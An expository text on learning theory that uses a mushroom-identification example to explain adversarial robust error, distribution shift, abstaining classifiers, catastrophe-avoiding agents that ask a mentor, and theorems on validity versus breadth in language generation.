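A bridge that holds forty tonnes will also hold thirty, so an engineer can learn about many loads from one test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software lacks this continuity, since a program can be right on one input and wrong on an almost identical one. Researchers study this problem in trained predictors by imagining an adversary who may alter each input slightly, for example by changing a photograph in ways a person would not notice. A predictor's *robust error* is the probability that a random input has at least one permitted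 alteration that makes the output wrong. This measure takes the worst case over the alterations but averages over the original inputs, so a low robust error is a stronger guarantee than a low average error and a weaker one than a guarantee for every input.

The robust error can be large even when the ordinary error is zero. Suppose 1,000 kinds of mushroom grow in a wood, any two kinds differ in at least three of the twenty answers, and the memorising guide has stored the forms for all of them. It makes no mistakes when foragers fill in the form correctly. But one misread answer produces a form that the guide has not stored, so it outputs "not edible". Its robust error against a single misreading is therefore the share of mushrooms in the wood that are edible, which could be most of them. A better guide would find the stored form with the fewest differences and repeat its label, which would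 be right for every form with at most one misread answer.

A class of finite VC dimension is PAC learnable, so a learner can reach a low ordinary error on it. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that a learner can also reach a low robust error, for any set of permitted alterations, provided that some rule in the class withstands all of them. But the learner may have to return a predictor from outside the class, which is what "improperly" means in the title.

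A simplified version of the construction shows why. It starts with 3m photographs of edible mushrooms. Each rule in the class mislabels one altered version of each of m photographs. For every choice of m photographs, some rule mislabels altered versions of exactly those m, and no two rules mislabel the same altered version. The adversary picks a rule and uses only the 2m photographs whose altered versions that rule labels correctly.

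1. The learner receives m examples, so it sees at most m of the 2m photographs in use.
2. If it has to return a rule from the class, that rule has m weak spots. The learner can keep them away from the photographs it has seen.
3. At least half of the remaining photographs are in use, and the learner can't tell which. On average, at least m/2 of its weak spots fall on photographs in use.
4. Its expected robust error is therefore at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4.

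The full class contains such a family for every m, so no number of examples is enough, even though the class has VC dimension at most 1. A majority vote among any three rules from the same family is not itself a rule in the class, but it solves the problem because only one rule misclassifies each altered version and the other two outvote it.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) notes that the number of examples required by the general positive result is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension, whereas ordinary learning needs a number roughly proportional to it. The result is also still a PAC guarantee, so a small share of the original inputs may remain open to attack. The designer also has to specify in advance which alterations the guarantee covers.

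### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued that robustness and ordinary accuracy can conflict, so that even the best possible predictor has to give up one to get the other. For example, suppose a guide labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous using their smell and a meter reading. The smell agrees with the correct label 90% of the time, and nobody can tamper with it. The meter always reads 5.01 for edible mushrooms and 4.99 for poisonous ones, but an adversary can shift the reading by 0.02.

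A guide that relies on the meter is always right without the adversary, but the adversary can make it wrong every time. A guide that relies on the smell is right 90% of the time with or without the adversary. If edible and poisonous mushrooms are equally common, no guide can have both advantages. To exceed 90% ordinary accuracy, a guide has to follow the meter in at least some cases where the smell disagrees, and the adversary can create the same disagreement for mushrooms whose smell was right. A guide with an ordinary error of δ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 9δ, for any δ up to 10%, so at 99% ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 9%.

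The conflict arises because the adversary can turn an edible mushroom's readings into those of a poisonous one. More training data would not help, since the limit applies to every guide, even one whose designer knows the distribution exactly. The limit is also unrelated to breadth, because this guide has only four possible inputs and the adversary adds no new ones.

Yang and colleagues replied that real image classes are well separated, so the small alterations that researchers usually study can't turn a typical picture from one class into one from another. If so, real images are more like the wood with 1,000 distinct kinds, where looking up the nearest stored form was both accurate and robust. Separation guarantees that such a predictor exists, but a learner still has to find it from limited data, which seems to be the harder part in practice. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust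 Learning* notes that low error under adversarial changes carries over from training data to new data less well than low ordinary error does.

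## What remains of a guarantee when inputs change, and does abstaining help?

A small alteration leaves an input close to one the learner might have seen. But when a forager takes the guide from the wood where it was trained to a meadow with different mushrooms, the new inputs may be nothing like the old ones. PAC guarantees don't cover this change, called *distribution shift*, because they assume that the environment stays the same. Ben-David (2012) notes in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that most guarantees in statistical learning make this assumption.

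### Two worlds

Suppose the wood and the meadow have no kind of mushroom in common. The learner receives labelled examples from the wood and any number of unlabelled examples from the meadow. Now imagine two worlds in which the wood is identical, but every kind of meadow mushroom that is edible in one world is poisonous in the other.

The learner's data look the same in both worlds, so it returns the same predictor. Each label that predictor gives to a meadow kind is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its meadow error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time there.

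The worst-case no-free-lunch theorem used a similar argument, but it holds only when the training set is limited in size. Here, more data from the wood never helps, because none of it is about the meadow.

Assuming that the true rule belongs to a small hypothesis class can rule out worlds where, for example, mushroom edibility reverses at the edge of a wood. This assumption still isn't enough to preserve a guarantee under changed inputs for a learner that has to answer every one.

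### What has to stay the same

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that people commonly make about the two places:

- **Same labels.** An input has the same correct label in both places. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*.
- **Similar inputs.** Take any two rules in the class and compare how often they disagree in the wood and in the meadow. The largest such difference, d, is small.
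- **A common good rule.** Some single rule in the class has a low error in both places. Its two errors add up to λ, the lowest sum that any rule achieves.

If d and λ are both small, then a bound holds for every rule h in the class:

error of h in the meadow ≤ error of h in the wood + λ + d.

The proof compares h with the common good rule, h*:

1. Wherever h is wrong in the meadow, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. The meadow error of h is therefore at most the meadow error of h* plus the share of meadow inputs on which they disagree.
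2. That share is at most d higher than the corresponding share in the wood.
3. In the wood, the rules disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that share is at most the sum of their errors there.

A guide with an error of 1% in the wood has an error of at most 5% in the meadow if λ is 1% and d is 3%. Unlabelled forms from the meadow are enough to estimate d. But λ depends on the correct labels in the meadow, which the learner doesn't have, so someone has to assume that λ is small.

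Ben-David and colleagues proved that both conditions are necessary, and that assuming the labels stay the same can't replace either one. The cap-width rules, "edible exactly when the cap is narrower than t", are enough to show why.

Suppose first that all caps in the wood are narrower than 5 cm and edible, while all caps in the meadow are between 10 and 12 cm wide. Thresholds of 7 cm and 15 cm both fit the wood perfectly, but the first classifies every cap in the meadow as poisonous and the second classifies every one as edible. Whichever threshold is correct makes no errors in either place, so λ is zero, but the learner cannot tell which one that is. The bound gives no useful guarantee here because the inputs in the two places are too different.

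Suppose the cap widths in the wood are all odd numbers of millimetres, those in the meadow are all even, and both are spread over the same range. Two cap-width rules disagree only on an interval of widths, and any interval contains almost the same share of both populations, so d is small. If every mushroom in the wood is poisonous, those in the meadow could still be all poisonous or all edible. Some rule in the class fits the meadow in either case, and the labels never conflict because no width occurs in both places. But if the meadow mushrooms are edible, no single threshold works for both places, and a guide trained in the wood is wrong about every mushroom in the meadow.

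One popular remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose cap widths in the wood are spread evenly from 0 to 20 cm, and mushrooms are edible up to 17 cm, poisonous from 17 to 19, and edible again from 19 to 20. The best single threshold is 17 cm, with an error of 5%. All caps in the meadow are wider than 19 cm, so a guide with this threshold calls every one of them inedible. A reweighting learner gives most weight to the widest caps in the wood, which are edible, and so calls the whole meadow edible. This cuts the error in the meadow from 100% to zero if the mushrooms there are edible, but raises it from zero to 100% if they belong to a poisonous species. Ben-David and colleagues show that the learner can be unable to distinguish the two cases, even if no input has different labels in the two places.

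In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner proved that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the domain grows, even when the two distributions are closely related and a small class of rules contains a perfect one for the new inputs. But most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the new distribution, and the number of labelled examples can stay at what the VC dimension normally requires.

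### Answering only where the rules agree

The two-worlds argument fails if the learner may abstain. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) call a learner *reliable* if every "yes" or "no" its predictor gives is correct and it otherwise outputs "I don't know". They also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor abstains on at most a share ε of inputs, which excludes a predictor that never answers. Valiant's original definition ruled out wrong answers in only one direction.

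The method is to keep every rule in the class that fits the training data and answer an input only if all the kept rules give it the same label. If the true rule is in the class, it is among those kept, so a unanimous answer must be correct.

Rivest and Sloan used this to learn complicated rules with the help of a teacher. One example is a simplified version of the American tax definition of a dependent, which combines conditions on income, age, family relations and college attendance. The teacher breaks the definition into seven simple steps and gives labelled examples of each step in turn. For each new step, the learner has to work out the results of the earlier steps itself. If its remaining candidates for an earlier step disagree about a person, it discards that example, so its uncertainty about one step never introduces errors into the data for the next.

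The final program is never wrong about anyone, and it usually abstains only in rare cases, such as a great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. With a teacher who divides the rule into steps and labels examples of each one, a learner can handle any rule that a reasonably small logical circuit can express, which is a very broad set. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can learn all of these rules from ordinary labelled examples. But the teacher has to know the rule well enough to break it down this way.

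El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no learner that guarantees zero error can answer more inputs than this unanimity method. The reason is the two-worlds argument applied to a single input. When two rules that fit the data disagree on an input, either could be true, so any answer the learner gives could be wrong.

The guarantee of zero error also holds under distribution shift, because a unanimous answer is correct wherever the input comes from. The shift can change only the method's coverage. In the first cap-width example, where the wood had only small edible mushrooms, the method abstains on every mushroom in the meadow.

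Abstaining protects against missing data, but not against a class of rules that is too narrow. The guarantee still requires that the class contain the true rule and that the same rule hold in both places. In the example with odd and even widths, every rule that fits the poisonous wood also labels almost the whole meadow inedible. If the meadow is edible, these rules agree on the wrong answer nearly every time, so the method gives that answer instead of abstaining.

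### How much does a learner have to leave unanswered?

For the cap-width rules, the unanimity method answers for almost every mushroom. After n examples, the only uncertain widths are those between the widest edible cap and the narrowest inedible one. A new mushroom from the same wood falls in that range only if it is the widest edible or the narrowest inedible of all n + 1 mushrooms. At most two mushrooms can hold those places, and the new one is as likely as any other to be one of them, so the guide abstains on at most 2/(n + 1) of inputs on average, or about 0.2% after 1,000 examples. This holds for every distribution of widths.

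Suppose instead that exactly one of the 1,048,576 kinds in the original guide is deadly, and nobody knows which. The hypothesis class has one rule for each kind that could be the deadly one. Its VC dimension is 1, the same as for the cap-width rules, because its rules can label any single kind either way, but no rule labels two kinds deadly.

This problem is easy for an ordinary learner. If all kinds are equally common, a guide that labels every mushroom harmless is wrong on fewer than one in a million mushrooms. But after 1,000 harmless examples, any kind the learner hasn't seen could still be the deadly one. A guide that must never be wrong therefore has to abstain on every unseen kind, which means more than 99.9% of all kinds.

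A learner can combine zero error with broad coverage for some classes but not for others, and VC dimension doesn't determine which. An ordinary learner returns one rule, and only that rule's errors count. The unanimity method has to abstain wherever *any* rule that fits the training data is wrong. Each of these rules may be wrong on only a tiny share of inputs, but their errors together can cover almost the whole domain.

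This difference also appears in the bounds. For a finite class H and m examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least 1 − δ the method abstains on at most a share

(0.69 × |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

of inputs, where the number of possible inputs can replace |H| if it is smaller. The corresponding bound for ordinary learning contains ln|H| instead of |H|. They use the class with one positive input to prove that, for some distributions, no method with zero error can do much better.

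The 3.5 billion mushroom rules have the same problem. Suppose a mushroom is edible exactly when all twenty answers are "yes". Half the mushrooms in the wood are edible, and the other half have exactly ten "no" answers, spread evenly over the 184,756 ways to choose which ten. For any inedible kind that the learner hasn't seen, a rule that requires only that kind's ten "yes" answers would label it edible. That rule also fits all the data, since every other inedible kind has a "no" to at least one of those ten questions. The method must therefore abstain on each inedible kind until that kind appears in the training data. It needs about 1.4 million examples to abstain only 1% of the time, whereas 2,660 are enough for an ordinary PAC guarantee with an error of 1%.

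For infinite classes, the method may have to abstain on every new point. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example using rules that divide a plane with a straight line, a class of VC dimension 3. All inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with one label on each arc. However many training points there are, a new point lies slightly beyond the straight segment between its nearest neighbours on the arc. Some line therefore fits the data but separates the new point from the training points on its own arc, so the method abstains.

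This distribution is artificial. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the share of unanswered inputs falls towards zero as the data grow if the inputs come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. They also give an efficient way to run the method for straight-line rules. The program adds each new input to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the two groups. It answers only if exactly one of the labels works.

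When labels are noisy, no rule can achieve zero error. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) aim instead to match the best rule in the class on the inputs the system answers. Under a condition on the noise, the system can do this while abstaining on a smaller share of inputs as data accumulate. The exact method is hard to compute, so they tested an approximation.

### A batch of unlabelled forms

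In the problem with one deadly kind, a guide could answer far more inputs if it were allowed a small error instead of none. It could label everything in the wood "harmless" and still have a low error there. But in a meadow that contains only the deadly kind, the same guide would always be wrong, and its low error in the wood would not reveal this.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) handles changed inputs by letting the learner see a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides where to abstain. The learner has n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs. The test inputs can be anything, provided that the same rule from a known class is correct on both the training and test inputs.

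Both parts of this arrangement are necessary. Without abstention, the two-worlds argument applies. Without the unlabelled forms, an adversary who finds one input that the guide gets wrong can submit it over and over, and the guide has no means of noticing. The paper's algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary predictor h that fits the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for another rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch, counting only inputs that the guide still answers.
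3. If there is such a rule, abstain from now on wherever it disagrees with h, and repeat step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the batch. This is because the true rule agrees with h on all the training examples, which makes it one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong more often, the search would have found a rule and continued.

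In the problem with one deadly kind, the algorithm abstains on a handful of kinds that are missing from the training data but common in the meadow. It doesn't need to abstain on the hundreds of thousands of other unseen kinds, since each is too rare in the meadow to matter.

The drawback is that the guide also abstains on some inputs from the wood. In each round, the rejected region contains no training example, so it is likely to cover only about d/n of the wood, where d is now the VC dimension and logarithmic factors are left out. There are fewer than 1/ε rounds, so the rejected regions together cover at most about d/(nε) of the wood. Setting this bound equal to ε balances errors against abstentions, at about √(d/n) each.

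Without distribution shift, an ordinary learner achieves about d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable here for some classes. Take the version of the guide with 60 questions, whose rules have VC dimension 60. With 10 million labelled examples and 10 million unlabelled forms, their theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that the guide gives wrong answers to at most 5.7% of meadow inputs and abstains on at most 2.8% of wood inputs. (The first figure is a share of all meadow inputs, not only of those that the guide answers.)

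The theorem can't limit abstention in the meadow in the same way, because the guide should abstain often in a completely unfamiliar meadow. The abstention rate in the meadow is at most the rate in the wood plus the *total variation distance*, which is the smallest share of mushrooms that someone would have to replace to turn one population into the other. If the wood and the meadow have no kind of mushroom in common, this distance is 100%, and the guide may abstain on every mushroom in the meadow.

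A second version of the theorem lets an adversary choose the batch after seeing the training data and the predictor h. This is much broader than the previous section's guarantees for small changes, since the adversary can submit any input. But if even the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs in both the training data and the batch, no learner can always keep errors plus abstentions below roughly √η. With an η of 1%, errors plus abstentions could therefore be about 10%.

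Goldwasser and colleagues also tried a variant that decides when to abstain without using labels. They trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. Most of the letters it rejected were capitals, and it was highly accurate on the rest. They warn against this approach when the abstentions would fall mainly on one group of people, and recommend collecting more varied training data instead.

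### Rejecting the whole meadow

Step 2 of Rejectron requires a program that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any given data, and for many classes nobody knows an efficient one. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, look for guarantees that a computer can reach in reasonable time. Their learner makes a single decision about the whole meadow, which is either to accept it and return a predictor or to reject it. The learner has to meet two conditions:

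- **Soundness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, the predictor's error in the meadow is at most ε.
- **Completeness.** If the inputs in the meadow have the same distribution as those in the wood, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Testing whether the two distributions are the same can take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features, so Klivans and colleagues compare only simple statistics. For the mushroom guide, these would be how often the answer to each question is "yes", how often both answers in each pair of questions are "yes", and so on up to groups of k questions. If any of these differs clearly between the two places, the learner rejects the meadow. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the label.

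These statistics are enough because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, and its average depends only on such statistics. So two polynomials that are close in the wood are also close in the meadow. The proof also requires one polynomial below the true rule and another above it, with a small average gap between them. Klivans and colleagues show that such polynomials exist for decision trees and several other classes when the training inputs follow a simple known distribution, such as all twenty answers being independent coin flips.

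Some classes of rules are much harder to learn, such as *monotone* rules, in which changing an answer from "no" to "yes" can never turn an edible mushroom into an inedible one. Without distribution shift, known algorithms learn monotone rules in time that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the square root of the number of features. Any learner that meets the two conditions above needs time that grows exponentially with the number of features. For 100 features, ignoring constants, the two times are 2^10 and 2^100 steps.

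Completeness is also a weak requirement. The learner must accept when nothing has changed but may reject otherwise, so a learner that rejects every meadow with even a slight difference would satisfy it. The learners in the paper do accept some changes, because they check only certain statistics, but the definition guarantees no coverage after a real shift.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

All of these guarantees either tolerate a few errors or rely on the learner abstaining. But some systems have to act on every input, and a single error may be fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that receives inputs one at a time. For each input, it either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of survival is the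 product of these probabilities.

The standard goal in learning from a sequence of inputs is only for the *average* loss per input to approach zero. Over a million inputs, an agent could make 1,000 serious mistakes and still have an average loss of 0.1%. Plaut and colleagues require the *total* extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the sequence gets longer. They also want the share of inputs on which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

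The agent never learns how risky its own actions were, so it needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that using the mentor's action for one input on a similar input adds risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. The agent doesn't need to know L.

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, for any agent that asks on a vanishing share of inputs, there is a situation where the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. A rough example shows how small risks add up:

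1. Divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into 10,000 equal cells, and let a coin flip decide which of two actions is the safe one in each cell. The mentor knows the results.
2. Let the wrong action carry a risk equal to the input's distance from the edge of its cell. This satisfies local generalisation with L = 1.
3. Spread a million inputs evenly over the cells. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it learns the safe action for at most 1,000 cells and has to guess in the other 9,000.
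4. It then takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 0.000025. Its chance of survival is about one in 75,000.

An agent that asks more often would do better here, but for a longer sequence the adversary can use more cells.

The coin flips make the mentor's policy patternless, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the standard theory. Either of two conditions is sufficient. The first is that the class has finite *Littlestone dimension*, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner by choosing inputs one at a time. The cap-width rules fail this condition because an adversary can always pick a width in the middle of the remaining uncertain range. The second is that the class has finite VC dimension and the adversary can only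 choose input distributions that are not too concentrated. Under either condition, the total extra risk and the rate of asking both approach zero.

For cap widths, the unanimity method already gives such an agent if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. The agent asks the mentor only when a width falls in the uncertain range, which happens with probability at most 2/t on the t-th input (for t ≥ 2). Over a million inputs, it asks about 28 questions on average and makes no mistakes. In the problem with one deadly kind, the same agent has to ask about every new kind until it meets the deadly one.

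An agent without a mentor has to learn for itself what its actions do. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, an agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its performance eventually approaches the best possible in every environment of some large class. The *strong* version requires performance to stay close to the best possible from some point on, while the *weak* version requires this only on average over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent that plans only a limited number of steps ahead and achieves the strong version in all computable environments. The agent is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so.

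Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that such breadth over environments is dangerous. An asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything infinitely often, since an option it has stopped trying might be the best one in some environment that has looked the same so far. As a result, every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they call incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the environment never guarantees the agent near-maximal rewards forever, but the conclusion holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

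The agent in Plaut and colleagues' theorem doesn't face this problem because it is compared with the mentor, who may be far from optimal. It never has to try an action merely because nobody has tried it.

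## Must a model that generates widely also generate falsehoods?

The systems in the previous sections label an input or choose an action. A chatbot writes text, and most requests have many acceptable answers, so breadth can also mean how much of the set of valid outputs a system can produce. A model that only ever writes "Paris is in France" makes no mistakes but has almost no breadth in this sense. Several theorems address whether a generator can produce a wide range of valid outputs without producing invalid ones, which is close to Floridi's question. Some prove that errors are unavoidable, but only under strict definitions of breadth or for models that imitate the statistics of their training data.

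### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes generation as a game. A *language* here is any infinite set of strings, which represents the valid outputs. The generator knows a list of candidate languages, which serves as the hypothesis class. The list must be *countable*, meaning that it may be infinite but every language has a numbered place on it. An adversary secretly picks one language as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and it is never told whether that string was valid. It succeeds if all its outputs are valid from some step onwards, however late that step comes.

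In an older version of the game, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner has to name the target instead. This is often impossible. Suppose the candidates are "all integers" and, for each integer a, "a and upwards". The adversary can proceed as follows:

1. Reveal 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "0 and upwards". It must do so eventually, since that could be the target.
2. Reveal −1 and continue upwards until the learner names "−1 and upwards".
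3. Do the same with −2, −3 and so on.

Every integer eventually appears, so the target is "all integers", but the learner has named a wrong language infinitely many times. Generation is easy in the same example, because a generator that always outputs a number larger than any it has seen is right whichever language is the target.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable collection. The generator can't simply use the first language on the list that fits the examples. That language might contain the whole target and some invalid strings as well, in which case no example would ever rule it out. Their method takes three actions at step t:

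1. Among the first t languages on the list, keep those that contain every example so far.
2. Call a kept language *critical* if it lies inside every kept language that comes before it. The critical languages are therefore nested, each inside the one before.
3. Output an unseen string from the last critical language.

Any language listed before the target that doesn't contain the whole target lacks some string of it, and the generator discards that language when the adversary reveals the string. After finitely many steps, every remaining language listed before the target contains it, so the target is critical from then on. The last critical language is then either the target or a subset of it, so all its strings are valid, although the generator never detects when this point has been reached.

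The subset may be very thin. Suppose the target is the set of all positive integers, and the list includes, for every finite set of positive integers and every n, a language consisting of that finite set and all multiples of n. Whatever examples the adversary has revealed, combining them with the multiples of a million gives a candidate, as does combining them with the multiples of a billion. The method can move to smaller and smaller candidates and end up producing only multiples of some huge number, although every positive integer is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether a generator can avoid it and still be valid.

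### When full breadth forces errors

Researchers study this question by letting the generator offer a set of strings at each step, much as a chatbot could write many different texts at any moment. The strictest requirement, *exact breadth*, is that from some step onwards the set contains every unseen valid string and nothing else.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that exact breadth is impossible for any collection in which no learner can identify the target. Their proof requires a method for deciding whether the generator can output a given string, and such a method exists for every system that writes one token at a time. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), they removed this condition, showing that exact breadth is possible for a collection if and only if some learner can identify the target.

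Dana Angluin had already worked out the condition for this. Every language L in the collection must have a finite subset T, called a *tell-tale*, such that no other language in the collection contains T and lies entirely inside L. In the integer example, "all integers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits the language that starts at the set's smallest member. The regular languages, which are the patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, also fail the condition, and human language is far more complicated than they are.

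A milder requirement, *approximate breadth*, lets the generator miss finitely many valid strings. A version of the earlier deadly-mushroom problem with infinitely many kinds of mushroom shows how much this helps. The kinds are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all are harmless or exactly one is deadly. The generator sees harmless kinds and has to list more of them.

To achieve exact breadth, the generator would have to work out whether an unseen kind is deadly or just hasn't been revealed yet. The adversary can prevent this by holding back one kind until the generator drops it from the list, then revealing it and holding back another, and so on forever. But a generator can achieve approximate breadth by listing every unseen kind except the lowest-numbered one. If one kind is deadly, it eventually becomes the lowest-numbered unseen kind and remains so, and the list contains no errors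 from then on. If no kind is deadly, the list leaves out only one harmless kind at any time.

Approximate breadth needs only a weaker form of Angluin's condition, in which a candidate containing T may lie inside L if it lacks only finitely many of L's strings. The mushroom example satisfies this. The integer example does not, because "a and upwards" lacks infinitely many integers. Kalavasis and colleagues also worked out what happens if the generator may include some invalid strings:

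| Valid strings in the generator's set | No invalid strings | Finitely many invalid strings | Infinitely many invalid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Possible under Angluin's condition | Possible under the weaker condition | Always possible |
| All but finitely many | Possible under the weaker condition | Possible under the weaker condition | Always possible |
| Infinitely many | Always possible | Always possible | Always possible |

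"Always" means for every countable collection. Allowing a finite number of errors helps in the top row. In the mushroom example, the generator can list every kind and be wrong about at most one. In the integer example, no finite number of errors is enough to let the generator cover all but finitely many valid strings. The requirements in the last column are of little use because a generator can meet them by offering every possible string.

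Developers usually stop training and release a fixed model, so it also matters whether the generator's set ever stops changing. If it must eventually stop, approximate breadth without errors becomes as hard as exact breadth. When all mushrooms are harmless, the smallest missing number grows forever, so the list never stops changing.

These limits also hold when examples are drawn independently at random instead of chosen by an adversary. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the probability of failure can fall exponentially with the number of examples when breadth isn't required, but doesn't go to zero when exact breadth is required and the collection fails Angluin's condition.

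In both versions of the game, the generator sees no examples of *invalid* strings. If it sees these too, validity and exact breadth are compatible for every countable collection. The generator can use the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong language ahead of the target differs from the target on some string, and that string's label eventually rules out the wrong language. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that the feedback developers give a model after its initial training, which marks some outputs as bad, could help in the same way.

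### Covering half of the valid strings

Exact and approximate breadth both concern what the generator could output at a single moment. A generator can miss infinitely many strings at every moment and still cover a lot over time. In the integer example, numbers below the smallest one seen so far are unsafe. But once the adversary reveals −1,000, all unseen numbers between −1,000 and 0 are safe.

*Density* measures coverage over the whole run. Given an order on the strings, for example by importance, it is the fraction of the first n valid strings that the generator ever outputs, as n grows. *Lower density* is the level that this fraction stays above in the long run, apart from arbitrarily small dips. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, summarise their earlier result that, for every countable collection, some generator eventually stops making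 errors and reaches a lower density of 1/2. No generator can guarantee more, even if it knows the target, because the adversary takes turns with it and can output about half the strings first. If the generator outputs C strings per turn, the limit rises to C/(C + 1), or 90% for nine strings.

By this measure, a generator can achieve breadth without giving up validity, but it may produce important strings extremely late. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a string only if it appears before a deadline that depends on its rank. The paper proves that for some collections, any generator that eventually stops making errors has lower density zero, however late the deadlines are.

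A simple collection of this kind has one candidate for each j, containing all numbers up to j and all powers of two. The collection also contains the language of all positive integers, which is the target. The adversary picks a j and reveals only numbers that fit that candidate. Since that candidate could be the target, a generator that eventually stops making errors must at some point restrict itself to the candidate's numbers. The numbers up to j soon run out, leaving only powers of two, and only 30 of the first billion positive integers are powers of two. The adversary waits until the deadlines for a long stretch of numbers have passed, then repeats this with a larger j.

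The generator can do better if it keeps making errors at a rate that falls towards zero. Ganju and colleagues show that it can then reach a timely density of 1/2, as long as the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank. For example, if the kth string is due by step k², the share of errors among the first t outputs must shrink more slowly than 1/√t, which is one in a thousand after a million steps. If the share shrinks faster than that, the timely density can be zero. If the kth string is due by step 100k, or any other fixed multiple of k, allowing a vanishing error rate does not help in the worst case.

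### Missing regions and richer collections

A generator with a density of 1/2 might still cover almost none of the valid strings about one topic. To detect such gaps, Kleinberg and Wei assign each string a point in space, much as language models represent texts by lists of numbers, and measure coverage in every box that contains enough valid strings. When the strings lie along a line, the best achievable coverage can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the collection and the target. A single generator can achieve the best value for every target and still eventually stop making errors.

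In two or more dimensions, this may fail. Achieving the best possible coverage for one target may require worse coverage for another, so the generator's designer has to decide which targets matter most. Boxes with an enormous volume but very few valid strings can also force the coverage to zero, even when the target is known, so Kleinberg and Wei exclude them.

All these results are for countable collections. With an uncountable collection, such as the collection of all infinite sets of strings, a generator can be wrong every time, because the adversary can leave out every string the generator outputs and build the target from the rest. This argument is closely related to the no-free-lunch argument.

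In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study the cases in between. For every error rate above zero, they construct a collection for which that is the lowest long-run rate a generator can achieve. They also construct a collection that a generator can handle with finitely many errors, but only at a density of zero, and allowing more errors doesn't raise that density. Other collections have both a minimum error rate, however little the generator covers, and a maximum density, however often it errs.

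So extra errors don't always make a generator broader. But these collections are uncountable, and there are only countably many computer programs, so the collections must contain languages that no program can recognise. It is unclear whether anything like them arises in practice.

### Learning to sample

The limit theorems assume infinite languages and do not give the number of examples after which a generator is reliable. Real systems produce texts of limited length, so they have finitely many possible outputs and therefore finitely many candidate languages. Any finite collection of languages satisfies Angluin's condition, so for these systems the more relevant question is how many examples a good generator needs.

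Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, study this for strings of n yes/no answers, like the forms in the mushroom guide. The learner sees valid strings drawn uniformly at random. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, it must return a generator whose output distribution is within total variation distance ε of that uniform distribution. When it does, the generator outputs an invalid string with probability at most ε, and the valid strings it never outputs make up at most a fraction ε of all valid strings.

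If computing time doesn't matter, a number of examples that grows with the VC dimension is enough. For the 3.5 billion mushroom rules, the strict learner from earlier, which drops each requirement that an edible mushroom violates, needs very few examples. If the true rule ignores a question, a random edible mushroom is equally likely to have either answer, so 20 random examples all agree on it with probability 1 in 524,288. There are at most 20 such questions, so the learner finds the exact rule with a probability above 99.99%. It can then pick uniformly from all the edible kinds, and only those, by filling in the ignored answers at random.

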